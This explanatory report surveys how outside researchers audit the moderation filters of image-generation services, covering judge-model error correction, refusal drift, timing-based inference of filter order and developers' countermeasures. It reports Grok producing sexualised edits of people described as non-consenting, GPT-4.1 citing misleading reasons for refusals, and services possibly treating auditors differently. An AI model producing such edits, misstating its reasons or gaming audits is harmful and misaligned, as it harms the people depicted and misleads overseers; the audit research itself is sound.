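Stability AI's three models also had similar refusal rates, differing by no more than one percentage point in any of the five categories for the 60-word descriptions and keyword lists. All three refused 5 per cent of the longer descriptions of comic and cartoon characters, and none refused any of the longer descriptions of superheroes. A shared text filter fits these results better than an image filter, which would probably have produced less even rates because the three models would draw different pictures from the same prompt. However, 5 per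 cent here is only about four prompts, and only a list of the refused prompts could confirm that all three models refused the same ones.

The researchers reached Stability AI's models through Amazon Bedrock, a hosting platform, so a shared filter could belong to either company. Amazon's own models, also hosted there, refused far more requests, which shows at least that Bedrock did not apply Amazon's strictest filter to every model it hosted.

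Amazon's two models responded similarly to named subjects but not to described ones. Titan refused 39 per cent of the longer celebrity descriptions, while Nova Canvas refused 1 per cent. Amazon might have used the same name filter for both models, followed by different filters in each. OpenAI's two models had fairly close refusal totals, but DALL·E 3 was the only proprietary model that refused logos more than any other category, at 24 per cent. The two models therefore probably do not share all their filters, which is consistent with what Villa and colleagues found for DALL·E 2 and DALL·E 3.

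### Nano Banana's unknown errors

The refusal rate for Nano Banana is less certain than the others because the researchers had to infer its refusals from "unknown" errors. Fewer than five prompts produced that error on the other services, so it was not a common technical fault there.

Nano Banana's errors were concentrated in the celebrity descriptions. It returned errors for 39 per cent of the 30-word descriptions and 34 per cent of the 60-word ones, but for only 4 per cent of the keyword lists about the same celebrities. That comes to about 67 errors, a third of its total, from a tenth of the prompts.

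Some of these errors may not have been refusals. The descriptions are ordinary sentences about a person and don't ask for a picture. Nano Banana can answer in text, and the researchers' software might have received a text-only answer as an unknown error. But most descriptions of fictional characters are also plain sentences, and they rarely caused the error, so a restriction on pictures of real people may be the better explanation. If none of the 67 were refusals, Nano Banana's refusal rate would fall from 11 to about 7 per cent. Google documents separate signals for refusals, so a tester who saved the full responses could probably determine which errors were refusals.

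### Testing the judge

The refusal counts come from error codes, but all the figures for recognised subjects depend on the vision-language model. The Sony AI researchers compared 14 such models on 14,809 images that people had labelled, and chose the one with the best results. It had an F1 score of 71.3 per cent and an accuracy of 67.7 per cent, so it was wrong about nearly one image in three.

These two figures, with the 6,885 positive and 7,924 negative images in the test set, are enough to work out what kinds of mistake it made. An accuracy of 67.7 per cent means about 4,783 errors. If TP is the number of positive images that the judge correctly flagged, the F1 formula given earlier becomes

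F1 = 2TP / (2TP + errors),

which gives a TP of about 5,942. The judge therefore caught 86.3 per cent of the positive images (its sensitivity) and correctly passed only 51.5 per cent of the negative ones (its specificity). It wrongly flagged about 3,840 images.

Errors like these can double a measured rate. Suppose a service delivers 1,000 pictures, of which 300 contain a protected subject. The judge flags 259 of the 300 and 339 of the other 700. A researcher who relied on these labels would report a rate of 59.8 per cent instead of 30 per cent.

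*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends a standard correction from medical statistics. If *p* is the measured rate, *q*₁ the sensitivity and *q*₀ the specificity, the estimate of the true rate is

θ = (*p* + *q*₀ − 1) / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1).

In the example, this is (0.598 + 0.515 − 1) / (0.515 + 0.863 − 1), or 0.113 / 0.378, which is 30 per cent again.

The correction fails when applied to the survey. The judge flagged 34 per cent of the images from FLUX.1-dev, which the formula turns into −38 per cent. A judge that wrongly flags 48.5 per cent of harmless pictures should flag at least that share of any set of images, but it flagged a smaller share for most of the models in the survey. Its error rates on the survey's images must have differed from those on the test set. For example, it flagged only 1 per cent of FLUX.1-dev's pictures from the celebrity keyword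 lists, so it can't have been wrongly flagging half of them.

The labels may be part of the reason. Labellers recorded whether each test image contained the particular subject the researchers had searched for, while the judge had to report any protected subject. If a search for one superhero returned a picture of another, the label would be negative and the judge's correct answer would count as an error.

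The measured rate for FLUX.1-dev is 34 per cent, but the true rate depends on a specificity that nobody has measured on its images. With the same sensitivity of 86.3 per cent, the true rate would be 21 per cent if specificity were 80 per cent, and 36 per cent if it were 95 per cent.

Correcting for a judge's errors can also distort comparisons between services. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) analysed this problem for language models. The correction divides by Youden's *J*, a measure of the judge's quality, so the effect of any mistake in the assumed error rates is proportional to 1/*J*. For the judge in the intellectual-property survey, *J* was 0.378, so a mistake of one percentage point in the specificity would move the corrected rate by up to 2.6 points. Fiedler also found that a judge's quality can depend on whose output it is judging. On biology questions,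 one judge had a *J* of 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for another's. In one test, correcting two models' results with the same error rates reversed their order.

Uncorrected rates can also rank services in the wrong order. Suppose 30 per cent of service A's pictures and 35 per cent of service B's contain a protected subject, and the judge catches 86 per cent of these on both. If the judge also wrongly flags 10 per cent of A's other pictures, perhaps because they are cartoons, and 3 per cent of B's, it will report 32.8 per cent for A and 32.1 per cent for B. Researchers can correct for this by having people label a random sample of each service's pictures and estimating the judge's error rates separately for each service. The Sony AI researchers had no such labels for the survey's own pictures, so its larger contrasts, such as Imagen 4 against Nova Canvas, are much more reliable than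 its small ones.

### Changing only the race in a prompt

A survey can also test a single service with prompts that differ by one word. Castleman and Korolova (2025), in *Adultification Bias in LLMs and Text-to-Image Models*, studied whether AI models treat Black girls as older and more sexually mature than their White peers, a bias that psychologists have documented in people. The experiments ran from November 2024 to April 2025. Part of the study tested whether Meta's image model refused inappropriate requests at the same rate regardless of the race of the girl or young woman in the prompt.

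The researchers used six sexualised prompts with different indications of age and changed only the race in each. They sent each version at least 15 times. Meta offered no official programming interface for the model, so they used an undocumented one and kept the numbers low to avoid being blocked. They could not make the same comparison for the study's three open-weight models because those models refused none of the prompts.

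Meta's model appeared less likely to refuse requests about Black girls than about White or Asian girls, but the differences were not statistically significant. Castleman and Korolova used Fisher's exact test, which calculates how often refusals would be divided at least this unevenly if race made no difference. The test is valid for small samples, but it can easily miss real differences in them. If the model had refused 14 of 15 requests for one group and 9 of 15 for another, a gap of 33 percentage points, the p-value would be 0.08, above the usual limit of 0.05. An 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between true refusal rates of 80 and 60 per cent would require about 82 requests per group.

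The study therefore hints at unequal refusals, and its non-significant result is not evidence that the model treated the groups equally. The researchers published the refusal rates as a chart, without the counts, so readers can't repeat the test exactly. Combining all six prompts would give at least 90 requests per group, enough to detect a gap of that size if the gap was consistent across the ages. Refusal rates also changed sharply with other small changes in wording, so the choice of prompts could matter as much as how many there are.

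Even a significant difference would not have shown which stage caused it. A text filter might respond to the race named in the prompt. An image filter could also produce a difference without any information about race, because the same study found that people judged Meta's pictures of Black girls to be older than its pictures of White girls, by as much as 2.2 years on average. A filter that blocked sexualised pictures of anyone who looked under 18 would therefore pass more pictures of Black girls. Labels showing which stage issued each refusal could distinguish these two explanations.

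Castleman and Korolova tried automated judges for those judgements of age, but found that the judges didn't describe the images faithfully. The researchers instead recruited 192 people, with six rating each picture. Recruiting people is expensive, which is one reason the intellectual-property survey used a model.

### Grok before and after its restrictions

Two surveys of the same service at different dates can measure the effect of a policy change if little else has changed. In late 2025, users of the social network X were asking Grok, the chatbot made by X's sister company xAI, to undress people in photographs. On 9 January 2026, X limited image generation on the network to paying subscribers. On 14 January, it announced measures to stop the Grok account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing.

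AI Forensics, a European non-profit that investigates algorithms, collected pictures that users had obtained from Grok on X. NDTV's *Grok Creates Sexualised Images Even When Told Subjects Don't Consent* reports that nine Reuters reporters tested the separate Grok chatbot.

| Dates | Product | What the testers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 December to 1 January | Grok account on X | People in minimal attire, in 20,000 pictures | 53% |
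| 13 to 14 January | Grok account on X | The same | Under 10% |
| 14 to 16 January | Grok chatbot | Sexualised edits in response to reporters' requests | 45 of 55 |
| 27 to 28 January | Grok chatbot | The same | 29 of 43 |

The first two rows come from AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026). They describe what users made, with no fixed set of prompts, so the fall could reflect different users or requests as well as new filters. Verified accounts made 22 per cent of the pictures before the switch to paying subscribers and nearly all of them afterwards. For this change in users alone to explain the fall, the paying users' earlier rate must have been below 10 per cent while everyone else's was about 65 per cent, which is hard to believe.

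Direct observations also point to a change in Grok itself. Gold (2026) reports in *Elon Musk's Grok appears to modify image generation after outcry* that the company Copyleaks found Grok answering fewer image requests, even from paying users. Sometimes it described a scene in words, and sometimes it drew a tamer or more generic picture than the user had requested. AI Forensics measured the low rate on 13 and 14 January, and X announced its measures on the 14th. The change must therefore have started before the announcement, which makes the announcement date a poor dividing line between outputs from before and after the change.

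The Reuters test was more controlled. The reporters uploaded clothed photographs of themselves and one another and asked Grok to make sexualised or humiliating versions, without requesting full nudity. They told Grok in various ways that the person had not consented. In 31 of the 45 successful requests in the first round, they had also warned Grok that the person was vulnerable, and in 17 they had said they would use the picture to degrade the person. They sent the same or nearly the same prompts to ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama, all of which declined.

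Grok's success rate fell from 82 to 67 per cent between the rounds. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.15, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of 32 percentage points to a rise of 3. These figures overstate the precision because they treat the requests as independent, although nine people sent them all and some requests followed others in the same conversation. Reuters could not tell whether the fall was due to the model, the policy or chance. xAI did not answer Reuters' detailed questions and repeatedly replied "Legacy Media Lies". The second round began at least five days after Reuters first asked for comment, so the company could also have reacted to the enquiry.

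Both Reuters rounds took place after X had announced its restrictions, so neither gives a rate from before the policy. They also tested a different product from the ones X had promised to restrict. Diciu, in *Elon Musk's X still allows users to share sexual images*, quotes X's promises, which covered the Grok account and Grok within X, with some blocks only in countries where such pictures are illegal. X did not say whether the separate Grok Imagine app would change, and Guardian reporters found that it still complied. The Reuters results therefore show that xAI still offered another way to make similar pictures after the announcement, not that the promised filters failed. The availability of another way may matter more to the people in the photographs.

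Only seven of the 24 unsuccessful requests apparently produced a message calling the request inappropriate. In the others, Grok gave no answer, returned a general error, or drew a different person who appeared to be computer-generated. Grok's refusal rate over both rounds would be 7 per cent if a survey counted only clear refusals, and 24 per cent if it counted every failure to produce the requested edit.

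Reports about the content on Grok's platforms are even harder to connect to a date or a filter. AI Forensics examined 2,000 user conversations with Grok in January, and most of the content showed nudity or sexual activity. However, *Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images* (Desmarais, 2026) notes that xAI had introduced a "spicy mode" for adult content in 2025, so nudity alone did not break the company's rules. In June, *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reported that explicit pictures were still on the platform. These pictures may be older than the restrictions, so their presence shows a failure to remove them but not necessarily a failure to block new requests.

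Errors by an automated judge also affect these counts, especially for rare content. In AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), Google's Gemini estimated that 2 per cent of the 20,000 pictures, or about 400, showed someone aged 18 or younger. If Gemini misclassified 1 per cent of the pictures of adults as 18 or younger, those errors would make up nearly half of the 400. If it also missed some pictures of people aged 18 or younger, the true number could still be higher than 400.

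To measure a later policy change, a tester could send the same requests before and after it, from the same kinds of account and the same countries, through every product the company offers. Harmless editing requests would serve as a control. Suppose compliance with the restricted requests falls from 80 to 30 per cent, while compliance with the harmless ones falls from 98 to 78 per cent because of technical faults. The best simple estimate of the policy's effect is then a fall of 30 percentage points, which is the 50-point drop for restricted requests minus the 20-point drop for harmless ones.

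## What query access cannot determine

Even a well-controlled survey measures only the behavior of the whole service, and more than one pipeline could have produced that behavior. A property of a pipeline is identifiable if enough observations of the available kind would determine its value. If two pipelines differ in that property but produce the same observations, sending more requests will not reveal which one the service uses.

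### Different pipelines, same refusal rate

Two services with different filter pass rates can look identical from outside if all refusals look alike and take equally long. Suppose one service has a text filter that passes 80 per cent of requests and an image filter that passes 50 per cent of the pictures it checks. Out of 1,000 requests, the text filter blocks 200, the image filter blocks 400 and users receive 400 pictures. If the other service has the same two stages with the pass rates swapped, its text filter blocks 500 requests, its image filter blocks 100 and users again receive 400 pictures.

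The tester knows that the two pass rates multiply to 0.4, but doesn't know either rate. Since neither rate can exceed 1, each must be at least 0.4, so neither filter blocks more than 60 per cent of what reaches it.

A signal tied to one stage reduces the number of possible explanations. If error labels distinguished input blocks from output blocks, the tester would count 200 and 400 respectively at one service and 500 and 100 at the other. An adjustable image filter can also help. If relaxing only that filter raises the share of requests that end in a picture from 40 to 56 per cent, the text filter must pass at least 56 per cent of requests. That rules out the service whose text filter passes only half. The image filter's pass rate has risen by two-fifths (0.56 / 0.40), but the tester still doesn't know the original rate.

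A tester may be unable to determine the order of two stages even after learning exactly what each one blocks. If two text filters with fixed rules check the same prompt, the prompt passes only if both accept it, so swapping the filters does not change the outcome.

### Harmless pictures from harmful prompts

A tester who sends the same harmful prompt 100 times might receive 70 harmless pictures and 30 forbidden ones. Prompt rewriting may have softened 70 of the requests. Or the service may not rewrite prompts, and the generator's training may have led it to draw something harmless 70 times. Both could also have contributed, with rewriting softening 40 requests and the generator avoiding the forbidden content in half of the other 60.

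Generators also leave out parts of a prompt by chance. Harmless prompts for equally complicated scenes can serve as a control. If the service draws nearly every requested object in those scenes but keeps omitting the forbidden one, chance probably doesn't explain the omission. It could still result from training, rewriting of the prompt, or a change to the prompt's embedding.

The revised prompt would help to separate these, but Urman and colleagues note that services show revised prompts through their APIs and not on their websites. Someone testing the consumer version therefore usually has only the image.

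### Random variation and drift

A prompt with a steady refusal rate of 30 per cent, sent once in March and once in June, will get different results 42 per cent of the time (2 × 0.3 × 0.7). A tester who sent 1,000 such prompts on both dates would see about 420 apparent changes in a service that had not changed. To detect drift, the tester has to repeat prompts on each date and compare the refusal rates.

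The most detailed example of such monitoring concerns text models, but its design would also work for images. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) collected 3,121 Wikipedia pages on 421 topics. They asked GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek's chat model to repeat each page, and ran the same pages through OpenAI's moderation classifier. They used a fixed version of each page so that later edits could not affect the results. Their software started a new round every two weeks for the chat models and every week for the classifier, and searched the responses for error codes and typical refusal phrases.

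Average refusal rates ranged from 1.2 per cent for GPT-5 to 3.9 per cent for GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 was also the least consistent. It refused 173 pages in some rounds but repeated them in others, more than the 122 or so it refused in an average round. The researchers describe the moderation classifier as constant between public updates, yet they list 92 inconsistent results for it. Some of their data come from an older version of the classifier, which may explain the inconsistency.

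In the week of 2 September 2025, GPT-5's refusal rate for pages on abortion rose from zero to 20 per cent because of two newly refused pages. GPT-4.1's rate reached 30 per cent shortly afterwards. To check whether this was chance, the researchers sent several of the pages to GPT-4.1 100 times each:

| Page | Regular rounds | Explicit refusals in 100 repeats |
|---|---|---|
| History of abortion | Regularly refused | 100 |
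| Abortion | Newly refused | 88, and the other 12 responses avoided the task less openly |
| Anti-abortion movements | Not refused | 75 |
| Skilled worker (control) | Not refused | 0 |

The regular rounds had missed a page that GPT-4.1 refused three times out of four when the researchers repeated the test. But they ran these repeats only after the apparent rise in refusals, so they had no equally large sample from before it. They concluded that refusals had probably increased but could only speculate about why. Texas legislators were debating a bill on abortion medication that week, but a change in almost any week would coincide with some prominent event.

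The evidence for another apparent change is weaker. GPT-4.1's refusal rate for pages on Israel's global image rose from 20 to 60 per cent in two weeks. The researchers gathered about ten pages per topic, so the rise amounts to only about four pages, and they report no repeated runs on those pages. Across 421 topics, a few jumps of this size could arise by chance.

A model's stated reasons for refusing can also mislead. In GPT-4.1's first round, 103 of its 166 refusals cited the length of the text. If that round covered every page, the refusal rate was 5.3 per cent with those refusals and 2.0 per cent without them. From 15 August, the researchers shortened pages refused for length to 19,000 characters, about the median, and tried again. Even so, 69.8 per cent of GPT-4.1's refusals cited length. Length was the main reason it gave for refusing a page on the persecution of Uyghurs, although it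 had repeated longer pages in more than 380 cases. When a chat model declines to make a picture and cites copyright or a technical problem, its explanation is similarly weak evidence of what stopped the request.

Dai and colleagues also had to change their measuring method during the study, because GPT-5 worded its refusals so differently that they needed an almost entirely new list of phrases. GPT-5 also tended to offer a summary or a censored version of the text, which they did not count as a refusal. Some of the difference between 3.9 and 1.2 per cent may therefore come from a new style of refusing. An image survey would have the same problem if a service began to return tamer pictures instead of error messages.

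Cost limits how often testers can repeat queries to address these problems. One round cost about $10 for DeepSeek, $55 for GPT-4.1 and $150 to $210 for GPT-5. Weekly rounds on all three models would cost between $11,180 and $14,300 a year. Sending every page 100 times, as the researchers did for the abortion pages, would raise that to more than $1 million.

### Experiments on retired models

OpenAI announced on 14 November 2025 that it would retire DALL·E 2 and DALL·E 3, and it removed them from its API on 12 May 2026. Villa and colleagues had presented their study in August 2025, so other researchers had about nine months to repeat it before the removal. According to Notebookcheck, some reports confused this with DALL·E's later removal from ChatGPT. Tom's Guide's *You have until August 30 to save your ChatGPT DALL-E images* dates that later removal to 30 August 2026.

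OpenAI also removed its older, text-only moderation models on 27 October 2025, presumably including the 11-category classifier used in the DALL·E study's comparison tests. A replication would therefore need at least three systems that OpenAI no longer offers.

Villa and colleagues removed the harmful prompts from the main file of their published data but offer an encrypted full copy on request. A reanalysis could correct a statistical test or reveal patterns that the original study missed, but it could not add the missing controls for server load or show whether ChatGPT's late errors also occurred with harmless prompts.

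The newer models may not last much longer. OpenAI set the shutdown of GPT Image 1 for 23 October 2026. It later listed a shutdown date of 10 February 2027 for GPT Image 2, less than ten months after its April 2026 version date. The company promises at least three months' notice for image models, half the minimum for most other generally available models. Peer review of an academic study can easily take longer than three months.

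The pipeline around a model may change even while the model stays available. OpenAI's list gives version dates for models but not for the moderation stages that check their inputs and outputs. A tester who requests the same dated model in May and September holds at most the generator constant, and OpenAI may have changed everything else. The new wording in its two 2026 system cards suggests that this can happen.

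### Accounts, places and interfaces

Two testers can also get different results on the same day because they use different versions of a service. Dai and colleagues wanted to know what ChatGPT's users would see, but OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT itself to programmers. They approximated ChatGPT by counting a page as refused if either the language model or the moderation classifier rejected it. The accuracy of their estimate depends on their assumption that ChatGPT works this way.

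Differences between languages can look like differences between countries. In early tests, DeepSeek refused a request about Taiwan in Chinese, English, Spanish and French but answered it in Russian. If a tester in Paris had used French and a tester in Moscow had used Russian, they might have concluded that DeepSeek applied different rules in France and Russia. Each tester needs to try both languages to separate the two explanations.

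A service may also filter requests differently depending on an account's history. Villa and colleagues suggest that companies could look for users who send many similar requests that alternate between success and refusal, since attackers often work this way. Careful testers can produce a similar pattern when they repeat prompts and change one word at a time. If a service tightened its filters for such users, testers would measure a stricter pipeline than most people encounter. Villa and colleagues propose this detection only for future systems, and a tester with a single account could not tell whether a service had adopted it.

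A tester can compare combinations of conditions such as account type, country and interface, but the number of requests grows quickly. Two options for each make eight combinations, or 800 requests if the tester sends one prompt 100 times in each. The comparison covers only the conditions the tester has thought of, so it would not reveal, for example, that a company was trying out a new filter on a random tenth of its users.

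### Safeguards that act before or after the request

If a generator draws a subject badly, its developer may have filtered pictures of that subject out of the training data, or the original collection may have contained very few. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) cites studies in which researchers examined widely used training datasets and found hateful, sexual and child-abuse content that others had overlooked. Tests of a finished generator could at most have suggested that such material was there.

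Offline review happens after the user has received the picture. Suppose a service delivers 20 forbidden pictures in 1,000 requests, and reviewers later find 15 of them and act against the accounts. An outside tester measures a failure rate of 2 per cent whether or not the review exists. The developer could reasonably say it caught three-quarters of those failures, and the tester could not check this.

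A tester whose account is suspended can investigate the cause only by risking more accounts. Suspensions can also bias the results, because accounts that sent milder prompts are more likely to last until the end of a study.

### How developers can remove the signals

Villa and colleagues propose six countermeasures against their own methods and the bypasses they found. Some would hide information, and others would change how the safeguards work.

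| Countermeasure | Inference it would defeat | Cost to honest users | Cost to auditors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay refusals to match the times of successful images | Whether a refusal came before or after generation | A longer wait for early refusals | No help from response times in locating a stage |
| Withhold revised prompts | What rewriting added or softened | Less help in correcting a picture | No direct way to separate rewriting from generation |
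| Translate prompts into English, or have the model reason about their meaning, before checking them | Which languages the original filters cover poorly | Translation errors and extra delay | Translation errors that look like filter errors |
| Remember refused prompts and refuse them again | Refusal rates and timings based on repeated requests | No quick retry after a mistaken refusal | Distorted refusal rates |
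| Send the browser only the information it needs | Internal timings and types of error | Possibly less explanation of a failure | No grey-box evidence |
| Use the same safeguards for every model | Differences between old and new filters | One faulty filter can affect every model | No older filter left for comparison |

Villa and colleagues suggest choosing a time at random from the distribution of successful response times and holding each refusal until then. If a service just added a random wait to each refusal, a tester could repeat the request and use the fastest reply. They fitted a standard statistical curve to the successful times for each of three services, and Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests found no significant mismatch (p = 0.894 for DALL·E 2, 0.190 for the DALL·E 3 interface and 0.108 for ChatGPT). However, the usual form of this test is too lenient when researchers have fitted the curve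 to the same data. Server load also changes during the day, so a developer would have to keep the curve up to date.

A service could disguise early refusals by holding every refusal until a time drawn at random from those of successful images, but this could still expose a filter that checks finished images. A refusal from such a filter already takes about as long as a successful image, and it would now arrive at the later of that time and the randomly drawn one. Half of these refusals would therefore take longer than 71 per cent of successful images (√0.5 ≈ 0.71). The developer could avoid this by delaying only early refusals. Users would still wait longer for those, since a DALL·E 2 refusal that took a quarter of a second would have taken ten seconds or more.

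If a service remembered the prompts it refused, testers could not measure its refusal rates accurately by resubmitting them. A prompt with a 30 per cent chance of refusal on each fresh attempt, sent 20 times, would be accepted about 2.3 times on average before the first refusal, and then refused on every remaining attempt. The tester would measure a refusal rate of about 88 per cent. An ordinary user who got that first refusal would have to reword the prompt or wait for the stored entry to expire. Villa and colleagues recommend that entries expire so that mistakes don't last indefinitely.

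Removing the revised prompt field from the response is not enough to withhold the text, because a user might persuade the chat model to repeat it. Villa and colleagues propose deleting the revised prompt from the conversation once the generator has used it. The service could restore it when the user asks for a variation on the picture. This would hide the text from users while keeping some of its value for editing.

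Translation and shared safeguards are easier to defend because they could improve protection as well as remove signals that auditors use. If translation closed the gaps in DALL·E 3's coverage of languages with little text online, it would fix a fault that auditors look for, but auditors would lose a way to study the filters. Villa and colleagues also criticise developers' reliance on undisclosed filters and call for publicly evaluated safeguards that many companies could use. Outsiders could test such safeguards directly instead of inferring how they work from delays.

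A survey that used many different prompts could still count how often harmless prompts fail or forbidden pictures get through, whichever of the six countermeasures was in place. The countermeasures mainly make it harder to explain those results.

### The dispute over black-box audits

Casper and colleagues argue that an auditor who can only query a system cannot examine it rigorously. They recommend giving auditors white-box and outside-the-box access as well. White-box access lets them inspect a model's weights and internal computations and train it further. Outside-the-box access covers documents, code, training data and the results of internal tests.

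Casper and colleagues argue that auditors who rely on queries cannot study a system's components separately. They give input and output filters as examples, so the argument applies directly to moderation pipelines. The results also depend on which inputs the auditors think to try. Without further assumptions, no finite number of queries can show that a failure never happens.

Casper and colleagues also warn that developers who know the tests can change a system's answers to them without fixing the underlying problem. A company might recognise prompts from a published benchmark, or an auditor's account, software or network address. The paper does not accuse any image service of doing this. Services can also treat testers differently for reasons other than deception, as ChatGPT did when it classified Villa and colleagues' browser as a bot.

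An auditor can check for special treatment by keeping some prompts unpublished and asking volunteers with ordinary accounts to send a random selection of harmless ones. If the volunteers and the auditor get similar results, special treatment is less likely, but it remains possible for harmful prompts, which the volunteers did not send.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum for an informative audit because it provides concrete evidence about the system itself. Auditors can query a system repeatedly, whatever its internal design. The paper describes the results as guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice, which is too strong for a service that varies by account or changes over time. Still, querying a commercial image service tests the filters, prompt rewriting and settings in use at that moment, which inspecting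 the generator's weights would miss.

Urman and colleagues similarly argue that auditors must test the whole deployed system and not just the model, because they found that prompt rewriting added stereotypes. Outside tests also depend less on the developer, who could choose which documents or logs to show an auditor. With these tests, auditors can find a failure that the documents omit, even if they cannot explain it.

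The two positions are compatible. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* leaves open when auditors need more than black-box access, and Casper and colleagues accept that queries are useful. For moderation pipelines, outside-the-box access matters more than many of the white-box techniques they recommend. Those techniques use a model's weights to find inputs that make it fail or to interpret its reasoning, but the weights would not reveal the order of the filters around the model. The Stable Diffusion safety filter supports their general argument because its public code revealed concepts and thresholds that auditors could not have learned from seeing which pictures it accepted or refused.

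Casper and colleagues worry that a weak audit can create unjustified trust. They recommend that auditors report what access they had. A finding that an image service "passed" 1,000 queries means something different if the auditor also saw each filter's decisions.

### Access that would answer the open questions

| Open question | Access that would help answer it |
|---|---|
| How much does each stage block? | Logs of every stage's decision on each request |
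| Why did a harmful prompt give a harmless picture? | Revised prompts, a switch to turn off rewriting, and control over the generator's random choices |
| Did the service change, or was the difference chance? | Fixed versions of the whole pipeline and a dated record of changes |
| Do accounts, countries or interfaces get different treatment? | Records of their settings and test accounts of each type |
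| Where is a filter's threshold? | The filter's actual scores and settings |
| How do offline review and suspension work? | Supervised inspection of a sample of cases |
| What did the developer remove from the training data? | The filtering code and samples of removed and retained material |
| Did the auditor get special treatment? | Logs of the auditor's requests and of similar requests from ordinary users |

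Ordinary logs would not show how much two filters overlap, because a request blocked by the first filter never reaches the second. To measure the overlap, the developer would have to run both filters on the same test cases, as OpenAI did for its April 2026 system card.

Fixed versions would need to include the moderation stages as well as the generator. Under OpenAI's retirement policy, some customers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity and keep using a model after its shutdown date. The policy does not cover whether the original filters would stay in place, so a researcher would have to find out before using such an arrangement for a replication.

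Casper and colleagues describe several ways to give auditors deeper access without letting them copy a model. A research interface could run an auditor's analysis on the developer's servers. Auditors could develop their tests on a mock version of the model and data, then submit them to run on the real ones. For more open-ended work, auditors could visit a secure site. The International Atomic Energy Agency already inspects nuclear facilities this way, with more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries. On-site inspection would also suit moderation records, which may contain users' private prompts and photographs. Unless the law gives auditors a right to such access, they need the developer's consent, and Casper and colleagues note that developers have strong incentives to limit access.

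Auditors could use ordinary queries to check part of what a developer shows them. For example, an auditor could send 200 requests without identifying them to the developer, then look for each one in the logs. If the developer had removed or falsified a random 1 per cent of entries, the auditor would have about an 87 per cent chance of finding at least one mismatch. The check would cover only the times and final outcomes that the auditor had recorded, not the internal decisions logged beside them.

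## Contracts, computer-misuse law and content law

Auditors usually need the developer's consent for deeper access. Anyone with an account can send ordinary queries, but opening the account means accepting the developer's terms, and several bodies of law also apply. A timing study is a useful test of where the limits lie. Suppose a university researcher pays for an account and sends 600 harmless prompts to an image service through its official API. The service wrongly refuses some of them, such as requests for spilled strawberry jam. The researcher uses the delays to infer whether each refusal came before or after the picture was generated, and never requests a forbidden image.

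### What developers' terms prohibit

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which apply to consumer products such as ChatGPT outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, prohibit attempts to discover the "underlying components" of its services, including its models, algorithms and systems. They also prohibit extracting data automatically and bypassing safety measures. Working out the order of the filters from response times is arguably an attempt to discover underlying components, even if the prompts are harmless. A researcher could answer that timing a reply is ordinary observation and that the clause targets people who want the code, and the wording allows either reading.

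Because the study uses the programming interface, OpenAI's business agreement applies instead. In the May 2025 version, OpenAI defined reverse engineering to include "model extraction or stealing attacks" and attempts to discover underlying components, but it also let customers use outputs to develop classifiers that they did not distribute. A surrogate trained to imitate a guardrail could therefore count as a permitted classifier or as a prohibited extraction. A newer version took effect on 1 January 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes to such documents.

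Consumers and programmers must also follow OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026). The version that takes effect on 20 November 2026 bans "unsolicited safety testing" and "circumventing our safeguards" without defining either phrase. It allows "model evaluation and benchmarking", but only in a passage about training other models and within the limits set there. The timing study does not circumvent any safeguards, but whether it counts as benchmarking or unsolicited safety testing is open to interpretation, and OpenAI decides first because it controls the account.

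Google (2026) prohibits adversarial prompting, which means writing prompts to make a model break its rules, except in its own safety and bug testing programs. Its general terms for US users ban reverse engineering only when it is done to extract trade secrets or other proprietary information. The timing study is less clearly a breach of these terms than of OpenAI's, because its prompts are not adversarial and the order of two filters may not be proprietary. But the April 2025 version of Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* prohibited attempts to reverse engineer or extract "any component" of the service.

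Google also has the broadest exception for research. Its *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) says the company may make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic reasons, or where the public benefit substantially outweighs the harm. *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* also mentions academic and journalistic uses. However, Google decides whether to grant an exception, and the policy is separate from the ban on adversarial prompting in its general terms. A researcher who relied on an academic purpose alone could therefore still lose their account.

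Midjourney's *Terms of Service* (2026) prohibit all automated tools and reverse engineering and limit each user to one account, so the researcher would have to enter the 600 prompts by hand and could not compare accounts. According to ConductAtlas' *Midjourney Community Guidelines*, the company grants rare exceptions to its ban on automation.

xAI, now called SpaceXSI, has similar rules for Grok. SpaceXSI (2026) bans adversarial prompting and lets people circumvent safeguards only if they belong to an official red team or have the company's written consent. Under SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026) for business customers, the company can slow down or block particular inputs without notice if it reasonably believes that a customer has broken the rules. This could spoil a timing study without the researcher knowing, because a deliberately slowed response might look like the work of another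 filter.

| Service | Reverse engineering | Automated requests | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT and OpenAI's programming interface | Prohibited, unless the law overrides the ban | Automated extraction prohibited in consumer products; normal use allowed through the programming interface | Case-by-case approval for particular partners |
| Google's general services | Prohibited for extracting trade secrets or proprietary information, unless the law allows it | Prohibited where a web page's machine-readable instructions forbid them | Google's testing programs; possible exceptions to the use policy for science and other purposes |
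| Midjourney | Prohibited | Prohibited | Rare permissions for automation |
| Grok | Prohibited, unless the law overrides the ban | Prohibited without authorisation | Official red team or written consent |

### Suspensions and lawsuits

The most likely penalty for breaking these terms is losing the account. OpenAI can suspend or terminate an account for any breach of its terms or policies, and the user can appeal. Google can terminate an account for material or repeated breaches, among other causes, and promises advance notice and an explanation where reasonably possible. SpaceXSI gives most business customers at least two business days to correct a problem before it suspends them, except in cases such as urgent security risks or repeated serious breaches. Midjourney can ban anyone at any time for any reason and does not refund the current subscription period.

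Published use policies do not show how often companies enforce them. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) reports that in 2023 only three of ten leading developers disclosed how they enforced their policies, and only two gave users any justification when enforcing them.

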